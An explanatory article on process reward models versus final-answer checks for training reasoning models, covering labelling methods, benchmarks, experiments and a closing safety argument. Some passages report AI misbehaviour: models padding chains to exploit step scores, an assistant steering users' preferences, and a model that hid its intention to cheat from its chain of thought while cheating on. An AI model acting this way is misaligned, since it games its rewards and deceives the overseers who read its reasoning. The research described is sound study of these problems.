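The method replaces human reading with a large amount of computation. A ten-step chain takes 80 continuations, and Shao and colleagues labelled about 440,000 chains. They still considered this far cheaper than human labelling. In best-of-N selection on MATH, their PRM also did better than one trained on PRM800K. They suggested this was because their dataset was four times larger and its chains came from models similar to those under test, whereas PRM800K's came from GPT-4.

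### Testing whether a PRM can find errors

Best-of-N selection tests a PRM indirectly, by checking only whether the chosen chain has the right final answer. *ProcessBench* (2024) tests directly whether a model can locate an error. It contains 3,400 chains on problems from GSM8K, MATH, and two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Human experts labelled the first wrong step in each chain or recorded that there was none, and the model under test has to do the same. A PRM's answer is normally the first step whose score falls below a threshold, often 0.5.

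The headline score, F1, combines a, the model's accuracy on chains with an error, and c, its accuracy on correct chains:

F1 = 2ac / (a + c)

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, so it stays low unless both are high. A process reward model (PRM) that approves every chain has 0% accuracy on chains with errors and 100% on correct chains. Its F1 is therefore 0, while an ordinary average would be 50%.

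The trace error rate of 51.8% that Lee and Hockenmaier cite is for Omni-MATH. The rate was 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH and 32.2% for OlympiadBench. Checking answers therefore misses more bad reasoning as problems get harder. These figures are for chains from 2024 models.

Other tests cover different errors and subjects. According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), language models planted specific types of error in chains for PRMBench, and people verified the result. Its categories include redundancy as well as soundness. The task in Big-Bench Mistake is to find the first logical error in a chain, and MR-Ben covers seven fields, including medicine and programming. Planted errors make it easy to test one type at a time, but they may not resemble the mistakes models make on their own.

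In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the ProcessBench task to 3,595 chains in science and logic. They tested 13 PRMs, nearly all trained only on maths, and found them much worse at locating errors in these chains than in maths. The PRMs tended to miss errors, while general language models acting as judges tended to report too many. The new chains also average 13.7 steps, against 7.1 in ProcessBench. Some of the drop could come from length rather than subject, because a longer chain has more steps where the error could be.

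### Monte Carlo, model and human labels compared

The Monte Carlo method was already common when Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who worked on Alibaba's Qwen models, compared it with the alternatives in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained versions of the same seven-billion-parameter model on Monte Carlo labels, model-judged labels and human labels. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct produced the model-judged labels by checking the steps in each chain, and the human labels came from PRM800K.

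| Source of labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Shao and colleagues' data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen chains | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model judge, same Qwen chains | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Training on human labels produced by far the most accurate error location, even though that dataset was the smallest. In best-of-8 selection, the four process reward models scored within 1.6 points of each other, and all scored below majority voting over the eight answers, which reached 66.2%.

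Only the two middle rows compare labels on identical chains. The human row also differs in dataset size and in the model that wrote the chains. ProcessBench's labels are human judgements of the first error, much like those in PRM800K, so a PRM trained on PRM800K has learned something close to the test's definition of an error. Still, its 16-point lead over the better Monte Carlo model is large, and the detailed results fit the known weaknesses of Monte Carlo labels.

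On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels for Qwen chains located the error in 12.7% of faulty chains and approved 41.3% of correct ones, compared with 35.7% and 87.3% for the PRM trained on human labels. So the Monte Carlo model's main problem on hard material was rejecting correct chains rather than being too lenient, as one would expect if many sound steps in its training data had been labelled wrong because the completer couldn't finish the problem. On GSM8K, where completers rarely fail, it had a higher F1 than the human-label model, 74.0 against 68.2.

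On MATH problems, the process reward model (PRM) trained on Shao and colleagues' data located 18.9% of all first errors, but only 9.6% of those in chains with a right final answer. The PRM trained on PRM800K located 48.0% of all first errors and 50.0% of those in chains with a right final answer. PRM800K contains few such chains, but the model's ability to find errors evidently carried over to them.

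Best-of-N selection doesn't penalize a PRM for missing errors in a chain's reasoning if the final answer is correct, because the chain still counts as a success. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues argue that tuning PRMs for best-of-N scores produces models that mostly judge the final answer. Four of the other open PRMs they examined gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of chains.

The source of the labels also affects how to combine step scores. A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels predicts the final result at every step, so multiplying its scores counts the same prediction repeatedly. Suppose its scores rise from 0.50 to 0.60, 0.90 and 1.00 as the model works through a hard problem. The product is 0.27 and the minimum is 0.50, even though the last score puts the chance of a correct answer at 100%. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that the last score worked best for Monte Carlo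 PRMs, while the product and minimum worked better for PRMs trained on human or model-judged labels.

To fix this, they kept a chain only if the Monte Carlo labels and the model judge agreed on where the first error was, which removed about 60% of the 860,000 samples. The PRM trained on the rest located errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. Shao and colleagues had left open whether hard or soft labels work better. The two performed about equally well on unfiltered data, but hard labels were clearly better on filtered data. Requiring more than one successful continuation for a hard label of 1 made results worse.

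The final PRMs, trained on filtered data, reached an F1 of 73.5 with seven billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. Both also beat majority voting in best-of-8 selection. The ranking in the table shows that a correct final answer is a poor guide to which steps are sound. It doesn't mean that locating errors well requires human raters, because these PRMs used no human step labels.

### Training without step labels or answers

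Gadetsky and colleagues trained a PRM without step labels or an answer key. They used the probabilities that an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, assigns to a plus or minus sign after each step.

Suppose that a chain has two steps. After step 1, the language model gives a plus sign a probability of 0.9. With that plus sign in place, it gives a minus sign after step 2 a probability of 0.7. There are three possible verdicts:

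- the first error is step 1: 0.1
- the first error is step 2: 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63
- neither step is wrong: 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27

The best-supported verdict is an error at step 2, but picking it would amount to using the language model as a judge. Gadetsky and colleagues instead put several chains and their proposed verdicts into one long text, so that the earlier chains serve as examples for the later ones. They then trained the PRM to propose verdicts that score well together. Giving every chain the same verdict would also score well, because the language model assigns high probability to such a consistent pattern, so they had to add a correction.

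On ProcessBench, the resulting PRM was up to 15 percentage points more accurate than the same language model judging one chain at a time. When used to choose among 256 chains from a small Llama model, it beat majority voting by up to 6.9 points, and in best-of-8 selection it was competitive with PRMs trained on human labels. The method still depends partly on human judgement, because its training chains came from PRM800K. Although the labels were removed, Lightman and colleagues had selected most of those chains using an answer key and a PRM trained on human labels.

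Later evidence suggests that labels still matter for locating errors. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compares several PRMs on ProcessBench. The 2025 Qwen PRM, which was trained with additional large-scale step supervision, performed best overall, while a PRM trained on pseudo-labels instead of real step annotations had a very low F1. The unsupervised PRM's success in best-of-8 selection is consistent with this, because best-of-8 accuracy barely distinguished the PRMs in Zhang, Zheng and colleagues' comparison.

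### Linking each step to the answer

Conditional reward modelling, which Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, proposed, gives the product of step scores a definite meaning. For each step t, the PRM predicts h(t), the probability that the chain goes irrecoverably wrong at that step, given that it hasn't done so already. The chance of reaching the right answer is then the chance of surviving every step:

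S = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

The reward for a step is ln(1 − h(t)), so the rewards in a chain add up to ln S. If the four-step chain from the earlier table had survival probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.97, its rewards would be −0.02, −0.05, −0.51 and −0.03. They add up to −0.61, which is ln 0.54, and most of the penalty falls on the third step.

Training uses both the final answer and the step labels. When the answer is right, the loss is −ln S, which pushes every h(t) down. When the answer is wrong, one loss term lowers S and another raises the probability that the failure happened at the labelled step. If training succeeds, the product S no longer penalizes a chain for being long, because the target is S = 1 for any chain with the right answer, whatever its length.

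Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained this model and several rivals on Shao and colleagues' data. In tests where every reward model was built on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the conditional model picked a right answer from 32 chains on 56.6% of MATH problems, 1.4 points ahead of the next best. With only eight chains, a standard PRM was ahead, at 54.2% against 53.0%. The conditional model's lead was larger in beam search, which scores unfinished chains and extends only the most promising. In the beam search tests with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 100 initial samples per problem, it reached 63.0%, compared with 58.8% for the best rival. It was also better than its rivals at ranking chains from different problems on a common scale.

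The drawback of this definition is that it counts every chain with a right final answer as free of fatal errors, so training on the face-mask chain would lower h for its nonsensical second step. The model's scores are consistent with the outcome because they measure promise, and a PRM of this kind is not trained to penalize trace errors.

### Scores with an estimate of their reliability

Six successes in eight continuations are weak evidence that a step's true chance of success is 0.75, because a step with a true chance of 0.5 would get six or more about 14% of the time. A standard PRM trained on soft labels still treats 0.75 as the exact target, and its output doesn't show how reliable it is.

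Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, trained a PRM to output two numbers per step. One is the predicted chance of success, μ. The other is a concentration, κ, which is high when the prediction is reliable. Together they define a Beta distribution, a curve over all the possible chances between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of:

σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

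With μ at 0.75, a κ of 4 gives a standard deviation of 0.19, and a κ of 50 gives 0.06.

The training data records how many of 16 continuations succeeded from each step, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the PRM assigned to that count. If similar-looking steps had 3, 9 and 15 successes, a narrow curve would make at least two of those counts very improbable, so a wide curve would give a lower loss. If the counts were 11, 12 and 13, a narrow curve would fit better. An extra term in the loss discourages narrow curves when the prediction is far from the observed share of successes.

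The tests used problems that combine text and images. In best-of-16 selection, a rule that marked chains down for uncertain steps beat a standard PRM by an average of 1.29 to 3.37 points, depending on the underlying model. Li and colleagues also used the reliability estimate to decide when to stop sampling. The system generates a few chains and stops if the top chain's pessimistic score is higher than every other chain's optimistic score. Otherwise, it takes a strong competing chain, cuts it off before a weak or uncertain step, and generates new endings from there. Compared with always sampling 16 chains, this used up to 33.57% fewer tokens and improved accuracy.

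The reliability estimate, like the labels it is based on, concerns the chance of reaching the right answer. A PRM of this kind could give step 2 of the face-mask chain a high score and a high concentration, and the continuations would support both.

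## Does marking steps train better reasoners than checking final answers?

Most of the published evidence for step labels comes from best-of-N selection rather than reinforcement learning. In the best-known experiment that favours step labels, the process reward model (PRM) was not used to train the model that wrote the chains.

### Grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues compared outcome and process supervision on GSM8K, using a 70-billion-parameter language model. For the outcome version, they put five worked examples in the prompt, had the model write 96 chains per training problem, and trained it further on the chains that reached the right answer. They ran five rounds of this. For the process version, they trained the same model to imitate the step-by-step solutions that people wrote for the dataset.

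Imitation counts as process supervision because every line of a human solution is an example of a good step. But nobody marked the model's own steps for this comparison. Uesato and colleagues introduced step labels only with the PRM, which they trained on 1,560 labelled chains from the imitating model.

At test time, each model generated 96 chains per problem, and a majority vote or a reward model selected one. The figures in brackets show how much the trace error rate depends on the rater.

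| Training | Selection | Wrong final answers | Trace errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Imitation | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Right answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Imitation | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Reinforcement learning on ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
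| Imitation, then ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Imitation, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

Under majority voting, the two versions had almost the same share of wrong answers, 23.5% and 22.3%. Imitation used hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words) of human writing per problem, while a final answer alone takes one to four. There is little reason to collect written steps for problems like these if only the right answer matters.

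The models' trace error rates differed more. Two raters checked 200 chains per model, all with correct final answers. On average, they found an error in 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's chains and 11.4% of the imitating model's. The bracketed ranges run from the share of chains in which both raters found an error to the share in which at least one did.

The raters disagreed about nearly a quarter of the outcome-trained model's chains. The ranges for the two models overlap between 7.9% and 18.0%, but that alone doesn't undo the comparison. Stricter raters would have raised both figures, so it makes more sense to apply one rule to both models. If one rater's objection is enough, the rates are 31.7% for the outcome-trained model and 18.0% for the other, a gap of about three standard errors. The gap between the averages is a little over two standard errors. If both raters have to object,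 the rates are 7.9% and 4.8%, or about 16 chains against 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The outcome-trained model did worse under every rule, but the evidence rests mostly on errors that only one rater marked.

The cleanest test of step labels compares an ORM with a PRM on the same imitating model, and the result was close to a tie. The PRM got nine more of the 1,319 test problems right and had trace errors in about two fewer chains per 200. The two reward models also weren't independent. Uesato and colleagues had so few chains with step labels that they started the PRM from the trained ORM, which had already learned from 96 chains for each of about 7,000 problems.

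### What the outcome reward model learned

The ORM behaved more like a PRM than one would expect from its training. On 913 steps that people had labelled, its predictions agreed with the step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time.

Some of this gap arises because outcome labels also mark the sound steps before an error as incorrect. A model given only those steps has no evidence of the later error, so it will probably predict "correct". But the pattern also held on the last step alone, where the two kinds of label differ only for chains that reach a right answer through a wrong step. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for a network than working out the final answer. They caution that this may be specific to maths, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

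If they are right, an ORM can provide some of the benefit of step labels without anyone labelling steps. Selecting with the ORM instead of by majority vote cut the imitating model's trace errors from 11.4% to 4.4%. In reinforcement learning, training on the chains the ORM scored highest, instead of all chains with right answers, cut trace errors from 12.4% to 5.5% for the model given no human solutions beyond the five in its prompt.

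Reinforcement learning with the PRM did no better. Uesato and colleagues built chains one step at a time, sampling 96 candidates for each next step and keeping the one the PRM scored highest. They then trained the imitating model on these chains. When it wrote one chain per problem, this model got 34.4% of the answers wrong, compared with 31.2% for the version trained on the chains the ORM scored highest.

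Imitation had a further benefit when the system could decline to answer. With the imitating model and the PRM, withholding the 30% of answers with the lowest scores reduced the error rate from 14.1% to 2.7%, about a fivefold drop. For the model trained only on right answers, the drop was about threefold. On pre-algebra problems from another dataset, however, all versions got 63% to 68% wrong, with no clear pattern by type of supervision.

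### Competition problems

Lightman and colleagues used the harder MATH problems, a stronger base model and nearly 50 times as many labelled chains. With 1,860 chains per problem to choose from, their PRM selected a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems, compared with 72.4% for their ORM and 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM's lead widened as the number of chains grew.

The two reward models were trained on different data, though. The PRM's training chains were mostly convincing wrong answers that an earlier PRM had selected. The ORM was trained on 100 random chains per problem, which made its training set about ten times larger. Lightman and colleagues also tried training the ORM on a mix of the PRM's chains and random ones, but it didn't improve. In addition, some of the ORM's training chains were labeled "correct" because they reached the right answer, even though their reasoning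 was faulty.

To separate these effects, they ran a smaller experiment with models that had used about 200 times less computing power in their initial training. Every reward model in it learned from the same chains, and the large PRM took the place of the human raters. Only the labels differed:

- labels on each step up to the first error, from the large PRM
- one label per chain, "correct" if the large PRM accepted every step
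- one label per chain, "correct" if the final answer matched the key

Step labels gave the best results for every amount of training data, and whole-chain labels from the large PRM beat the answer key. The gap between the two kinds of whole-chain label shows the harm done by right answers reached through faulty reasoning. The gap between the large PRM's whole-chain labels and its step labels shows the value of knowing where the error is, because the chains, the judge and the criterion stay the same. Lightman and colleagues call both kinds of whole-chain label outcome supervision, but a label that requires every step to be sound is closer to process supervision, except that it applies to the whole chain instead of each step.

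"Let's Verify Step by Step" explains the advantage of step labels by credit assignment, which means working out which part of a chain caused a failure. On a hard problem most chains contain an error somewhere, so learning that one more chain is wrong adds little. A step label also shows how much of the chain was sound. This explanation fits the experiment, but the large process reward model that supplied the labels probably judges more consistently than a group of people would, and its judgements may be unusually easy for a small model of similar design to learn. The advantage could be smaller with noisy human labels.

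Another test of the large reward models used 234 questions that were too new to be in the base model's training data. The questions came from recent Advanced Placement (AP) tests, which American high-school students take for college credit, and two maths competitions, AMC 10 and AMC 12. Each method chose from 100 chains.

| Exam | Questions | ORM | PRM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
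| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |

The PRM came first in every row, including those for subjects outside maths. It beat the ORM by only three or four questions on the AMC problems, but on the three AP exams the ORM did worse than a plain majority vote. The ORM evidently generalised poorly to new material.

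Lightman and colleagues kept the model that wrote the chains fixed throughout these experiments and deliberately left reinforcement learning for later work. They graded each selected chain by its final answer, so they measured whether step labels help find right answers, not whether the selected chains contained fewer trace errors. Their result is strong evidence that step labels can train a better selector, but it leaves open whether the same labels train a better reasoner.

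### Reconciling the two experiments

Lightman and colleagues attribute the apparent conflict with the earlier study to scale. In their smaller experiment, a little process supervision performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and process supervision outperformed it as the number of labelled chains grew. If they are right, the PRM trained on 1,560 chains was at a scale where the two methods perform equally well.

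This is plausible, but the two studies also used different problems, and trace errors are much more common on MATH than on GSM8K. On grade-school problems, faulty reasoning rarely leads to a correct answer, so the labels used to train an ORM already come close to judgements of the reasoning. Scale and difficulty could both have contributed, and neither study varied them separately with human labels.

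### Why developers turned to answer checks

From 2025, developers trained their strongest reasoning models mainly by reinforcement learning on results that a program can check. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the checks used in maths and programming, where a rule compares an answer with a key or runs code against tests. Nobody has to read the chains, so a developer can score as many as the computing budget allows.

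A common training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several chains for one problem, and each chain's reward becomes an advantage, a number that says how it did relative to the others:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight chains reach the right answer. With rewards of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right chains get an advantage of about 1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Training then makes every part of a right chain more likely and every part of a wrong one less likely. The nonsensical second step in the face-mask chain would get the same advantage as the sound first step.

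DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its R1 model in this way and published the method in January 2025. The paper lists PRMs among the company's failed attempts and gives three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether an intermediate step is correct is also hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, a model trained against a PRM will learn to exploit it, so the PRM has to be retrained, which takes extra resources and complicates the whole process. DeepSeek still considered PRMs useful for ranking finished chains and guiding a search, but judged the benefit too small for the computation they added to large-scale reinforcement learning.

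This account was influential because R1 performed so well without a PRM. But it is weak evidence, because the paper gives no measurements for the failed attempts, and DeepSeek says that its failures don't show the approach can't work. DeepSeek's doubts about labels do match the known faults of Monte Carlo labels. Defining a step has also become harder, since newer models write long chains in which they abandon approaches and return to them.

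### How models exploit step scores

A reward model approximates good reasoning. Best-of-N selection puts limited pressure on that approximation, because the candidates come from a model that has never trained on its scores. But Lightman and colleagues found that on the easiest fifth of problems, their outcome-supervised reward model did slightly worse as the number of candidates increased, because a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong chain that it scored highly. Their process-supervised reward model did not get worse on the same chains. Reinforcement learning applies far more pressure, because it changes the model until high-scoring chains become common, whether or not their reasoning is good.

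If training adds up a PRM's step scores, a model can raise its reward by adding unnecessary steps. Suppose a chain has ten steps that each score 0.9, for a total of 9. Ten extra lines that correctly restate the question, at 0.98 each, would raise the total to 18.8 without improving the solution. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues found that their models earned high scores by repeating correct but unnecessary steps, and that some ended up worse than models trained on answer checks alone. The reward models had performed well in best-of-N selection, so that test had not revealed the problem.

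They proposed two remedies. One caps the reward for each step so that extra steps can't raise the total. The other bases the reward on the difference between neighbouring steps' scores, so a run of steps with the same score adds nothing.

In *Stop Summation* (2025), Jie Cheng and colleagues also blamed the practice of summing step scores. They valued each step by the lowest score still to come, which removes the incentive to pad. Training with the usual sum collapsed almost at once. With the minimum, training on PRM scores matched training on final-answer checks in about 30% as many training steps. They got their best model by also checking the final answers for a tenth of the problems. Exploitation therefore looks serious but partly avoidable, though using the minimum can't stop a model from learning to write false steps that the PRM accepts.

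Uesato and colleagues had trained on PRM scores in 2022 without such a collapse. Their method chose each step by its own score, not by the chain's total, and limited every chain to 15 steps. It also ran for only five rounds, so there was little training in which the model could come to exploit weaknesses in the PRM.

### Beyond maths

The case for PRMs as selectors also weakened when researchers tested them outside maths. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025), Dong Bok Lee and colleagues compared reward models in 14 fields. Some models produced a score directly, while others wrote out an assessment first. Among the direct scorers, ORMs and PRMs performed about equally well. The ORM that wrote assessments gave the most reliable gains of all four types, while the PRM that wrote them was not competitive.

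Lee and colleagues blame noise in automatically generated step labels and the difficulty of scoring long chains in which a model corrects itself. A chain with a wrong step that is later corrected may still reach a sound conclusion. A PRM that has learned to reject everything after the first error will give such a chain a low score, whereas an ORM can learn to recognize that the correction worked.

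These results are stronger evidence against the typical PRM of 2025, which learns from automatic labels, than against step labels in general. The comparison also graded only the final answers of the selected chains.

### A theorem about learning from totals

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, outcome supervision doesn't need much more data than step-level supervision.

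In their setting, every step has a true reward. Process supervision gives the learner each of these rewards, while outcome supervision gives it only their total. The totals can still determine the individual rewards when chains share steps. Suppose a chain made of steps a and b has a total of 1, one made of a and c has a total of 0, and one made of b and c has a total of 1. Then b must have a reward of 1, and a and c must each have a reward of 0.

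Real data is less tidy, so Jia and colleagues fit a step-level reward function by least squares, choosing the one whose totals come closest to the observed totals. They then use it to estimate how well a new model will do. With high probability, the error in that estimate is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × ln(R/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of chains in the dataset, R is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the probability that the bound fails. C measures coverage as the largest ratio, over every pair of situation and step, of how often the new model produces that pair to how often it occurs in the data.

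The advance is defining C by single steps instead of whole chains. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, each of which can use method A or method B. In the dataset, the method at each step is random, but the new model always uses A. Half of the data at each step uses A, so the ratio for single steps is 2. Only one chain in 1,024 uses A at every step, so the ratio for whole chains is 1,024. Earlier analyses suggested that learning from totals depended on the ratio for whole chains.

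If a fitted reward closely matches the totals, its errors on each part of the chain are also small. The reward could be too high early in the chain and too low later, so that the errors cancel in the total. But the proof assumes that what follows a situation depends only on that situation and not on how the model got there. Many different beginnings therefore lead to any situation that occurs often in the data, and many different endings follow it. If the errors before that point varied a lot, the errors after it couldn't cancel them every time, and some totals would be visibly wrong.

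Jia and colleagues extend the result to pairwise preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model. The bound then gains a factor of V × exp(2V), where V is the largest possible total reward. The exponential term is about 7 when V is 1 and about 22,000 when V is 5. When rewards can differ that much, the better chain wins nearly every comparison, so the choices provide very little information about the size of the difference.

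### What the theorem leaves open

Its assumptions fit a chain of text poorly. A language model's situation at any point is the whole text so far, so two chains that begin differently never reach the same situation. In the ten-step example, the last step after ten uses of A would be a different situation from the last step after any other sequence, and the ratio for single steps would also be 1,024. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Outcome and process supervision remain comparable in theory, but the guarantees for both can then require exponentially more data as chains get longer. This comparison gives little indication of which learns faster in practice.

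The bound also allows outcome supervision to need more data than step-level supervision. For a given error, the upper limit on the data needed grows with the cube of the number of steps, which is a factor of 1,000 for ten steps and a million for 100. The true requirement may be far lower, but "no harder up to polynomial factors" still allows a difference that would matter to anyone paying for data.

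The theorem applies to a fixed dataset, but reinforcement learning on reasoning keeps generating new chains as the model changes. Jia and colleagues leave that case for future work. They also assume that the true reward function is among the candidates.

The theorem is also no evidence that answer checks teach a model to avoid trace errors, because it concerns how efficiently one can learn to maximize a given total. If that total is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the step rewards a learner can recover from it may be zero for every step except the last, and the face-mask chain would earn full marks.

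A soft Monte Carlo label estimates the chance of success after a step. In the same paper, Jia and colleagues prove that using this chance as a reward can train the wrong behaviour. They construct a case where the resulting model scores below the best one by at least a third of the maximum reward. The change in the chance of success produced by a step, called its advantage, is safe to use as a reward.

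Suppose the chance of success starts at 0.50 and rises to 0.60, 0.90 and 1.00 over three steps. The advantages are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.10, which add up to the overall gain of 0.50. The chances after each step add up to 2.50, and ten extra lines that left the chance at 0.90 would add another 9. Those lines would add nothing to the sum of the advantages, so rewarding advantages also prevents padding.

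Amrith Setlur and colleagues had already trained models on estimated advantages in *Rewarding Progress* (2024). They reported more than 6% higher accuracy than with an ORM and five to six times the sample efficiency. This fits Jia and colleagues' proposal that any gap between the two kinds of supervision probably comes from the algorithms. It also shows that step rewards can help even when all their information comes from final answers.

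### Where step rewards help most

Step rewards can help most when a model rarely succeeds, as is often the case for small models on hard problems. Suppose a model solves a problem 2% of the time and writes eight chains. All eight will be wrong about 85% of the time. Every chain then gets the same reward from the answer check, so every advantage is zero and GRPO gets no training signal from that group. A PRM could still score a chain with six sound steps above one with none. If a model succeeds half of the time, the eight chains are all right or all wrong in less than 1% of groups, so the answer check nearly always provides a training signal.

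The same arithmetic applies to a model that succeeds 98% of the time. Eight right answers also give no signal, although their chains may differ in quality. Step rewards might help here too, but more by increasing the share of sound chains than by increasing the number of right answers.

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) provided early evidence by using Monte Carlo labels to train a PRM for Mistral 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1% with the PRM and to 81.8% with an ORM. On MATH, accuracy rose from 28.6% to 33.0% with the PRM and to 31.3% with the ORM. The PRM's leads are modest, and models of that size have since become much stronger, but the experiment trained the reasoner itself.

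Step-level feedback might also help with tool use, because a task may require a long series of searches and calculations, each of which can go wrong. In *ToolComp*, Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on 485 such tasks. They trained an ORM and several PRMs from Llama 3.1 8B, using labels and corrections from GPT-4o. Each reward model then chose from 30 attempts by the same Llama model. The best PRM selected a correct answer 42.65% of the time, compared with 23.89% for the ORM. When a fine-tuned version of the Llama model generated the attempts, the PRM reached 60.25%, about 11 points ahead of the ORM.

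The size of that lead depends on how the step scores become one score:

| Rule for combining step scores | Right answers, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|
| Highest | 60.25% |
| Average | 25.74% |
| Lowest | 23.68% |
| Product | 23.06% |

The PRM would have done far worse than the ORM if its step scores had been combined by taking the lowest score or the product, the usual rules in maths. Nath and colleagues explain that the lowest score and the average heavily penalise an attempt for any wrong step, even if the model recovers, while the product favours shorter attempts. Taking the highest score ignores mistakes, and that score usually came from a step near the end of the attempt. A PRM used this way is less a check on every step than an estimate of whether the attempt succeeded. The rule was also chosen using results on the benchmark itself, which may make the PRM look better than it is, since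 the ORM needs no such rule.

The best PRM scored each step as a whole, including the tool's output, and reached 60.25% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 55.43% without the tool's output, and to 49.48% when the PRM scored parts of a step separately, such as the thought and the choice of tool. Step labels may have helped so much because the tool's output gives the PRM evidence about the world that a line of mathematical reasoning doesn't provide. But Nath and colleagues didn't use reinforcement learning, so they too showed only that step labels improve selection, not that they train a better reasoner.

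On present evidence, marking steps doesn't reliably train better reasoners than checking final answers when a program can check the answers and the model gets enough of them right to learn from. Process rewards have sped up training or raised accuracy in some experiments, usually with safeguards against padding and often alongside answer checks. The evidence that they reduce errors in the reasoning steps comes from older studies and small samples. Most later studies measured only final answers.

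### The safety argument for approving steps

Some of the interest in process supervision comes from concern about manipulation rather than accuracy. Uesato and colleagues argue that outcome supervision can reward a model for influencing its own evaluation. For example, an assistant trained to maximize its users' overall satisfaction might steer people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action when it happens, and later satisfaction doesn't affect the reward for that action, training doesn't encourage this manipulation, though the assistant might still influence people.

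Process supervision also selects for steps that people can understand. Lightman and colleagues add that it directly rewards a model for following reasoning that people endorse, instead of using a good outcome as a proxy for good behaviour. Safer methods often make a system less capable, a loss known as an alignment tax. They describe the tax as negative in this case because their PRM outperformed their ORM. They say it's unknown how far this result holds beyond maths, and the later comparisons make it doubtful as a general rule.

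The argument requires people who can tell a good step from a bad one. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip design, where a program can measure a layout's area and power consumption but judging each design decision takes detailed expert knowledge. The argument also requires step labels that don't depend on the outcome. Monte Carlo labels reward a step for leading to the desired result, so a PRM trained on them would score a manipulative step highly if manipulation worked. The argument therefore doesn't apply to much of the later research on PRMs, even though that research rewards individual steps.

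Maths may be a misleading subject for comparing step marking with final-answer checking. Bad reasoning usually makes a right answer less likely in maths, so rewarding right answers also discourages most bad reasoning. Uesato and colleagues expect the two kinds of supervision to differ more in fields where undesirable behaviour can produce a highly rated result.

Even when every step is approved, the steps may not be the computation that produced the answer. Most of a language model's processing happens inside the network, and the written chain may leave out what mattered. Training on approval rewards a model for writing steps that look acceptable, which it can learn to do without changing how it reaches its answers. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model for writing down its intention to cheat on programming tasks. Under strong pressure, the model learned to leave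 the intention out of its chain and kept cheating. OpenAI states in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that it keeps automated graders from seeing the chain of thought during reinforcement learning.

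## How can correctness and clarity be scored?

A program that checks final answers returns only right or wrong, but many proofs are partly correct. A proof can have a workable plan and a true conclusion but contain one step that doesn't follow from the steps before it. How many points the proof should lose for that step depends on the scoring scheme.

### One proof under three schemes

Here is an attempt to prove that p² − 1 is a multiple of 24 for every prime number p above 3:

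1. p² − 1 = (p − 1)(p + 1).
2. Since p is odd, p − 1 and p + 1 are both even, so their product is a multiple of 8.
3. One of the neighbouring numbers p − 1, p and p + 1 is a multiple of 3, and it can't be p, so the product is also a multiple of 3.
4. Since 8 and 3 have no common factor, the product is a multiple of 24.
5. For example, 7² − 1 = 48, which is 2 × 24.

Step 2 has a gap. The product of two even numbers is always a multiple of 4, but not always of 8, as 2 × 6 = 12 shows. The claim is true here because p − 1 and p + 1 are consecutive even numbers, so one of them is a multiple of 4. Adding that clause repairs the proof.

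A rater who gives one verdict for the whole proof has to decide whether the gap is fatal. A strict rater fails the proof, giving it the same score as an attempt that consists only of the example in step 5, while a lenient rater passes it, giving it the same score as a complete proof. Neither verdict shows where the gap is or how easily the writer could fill it.

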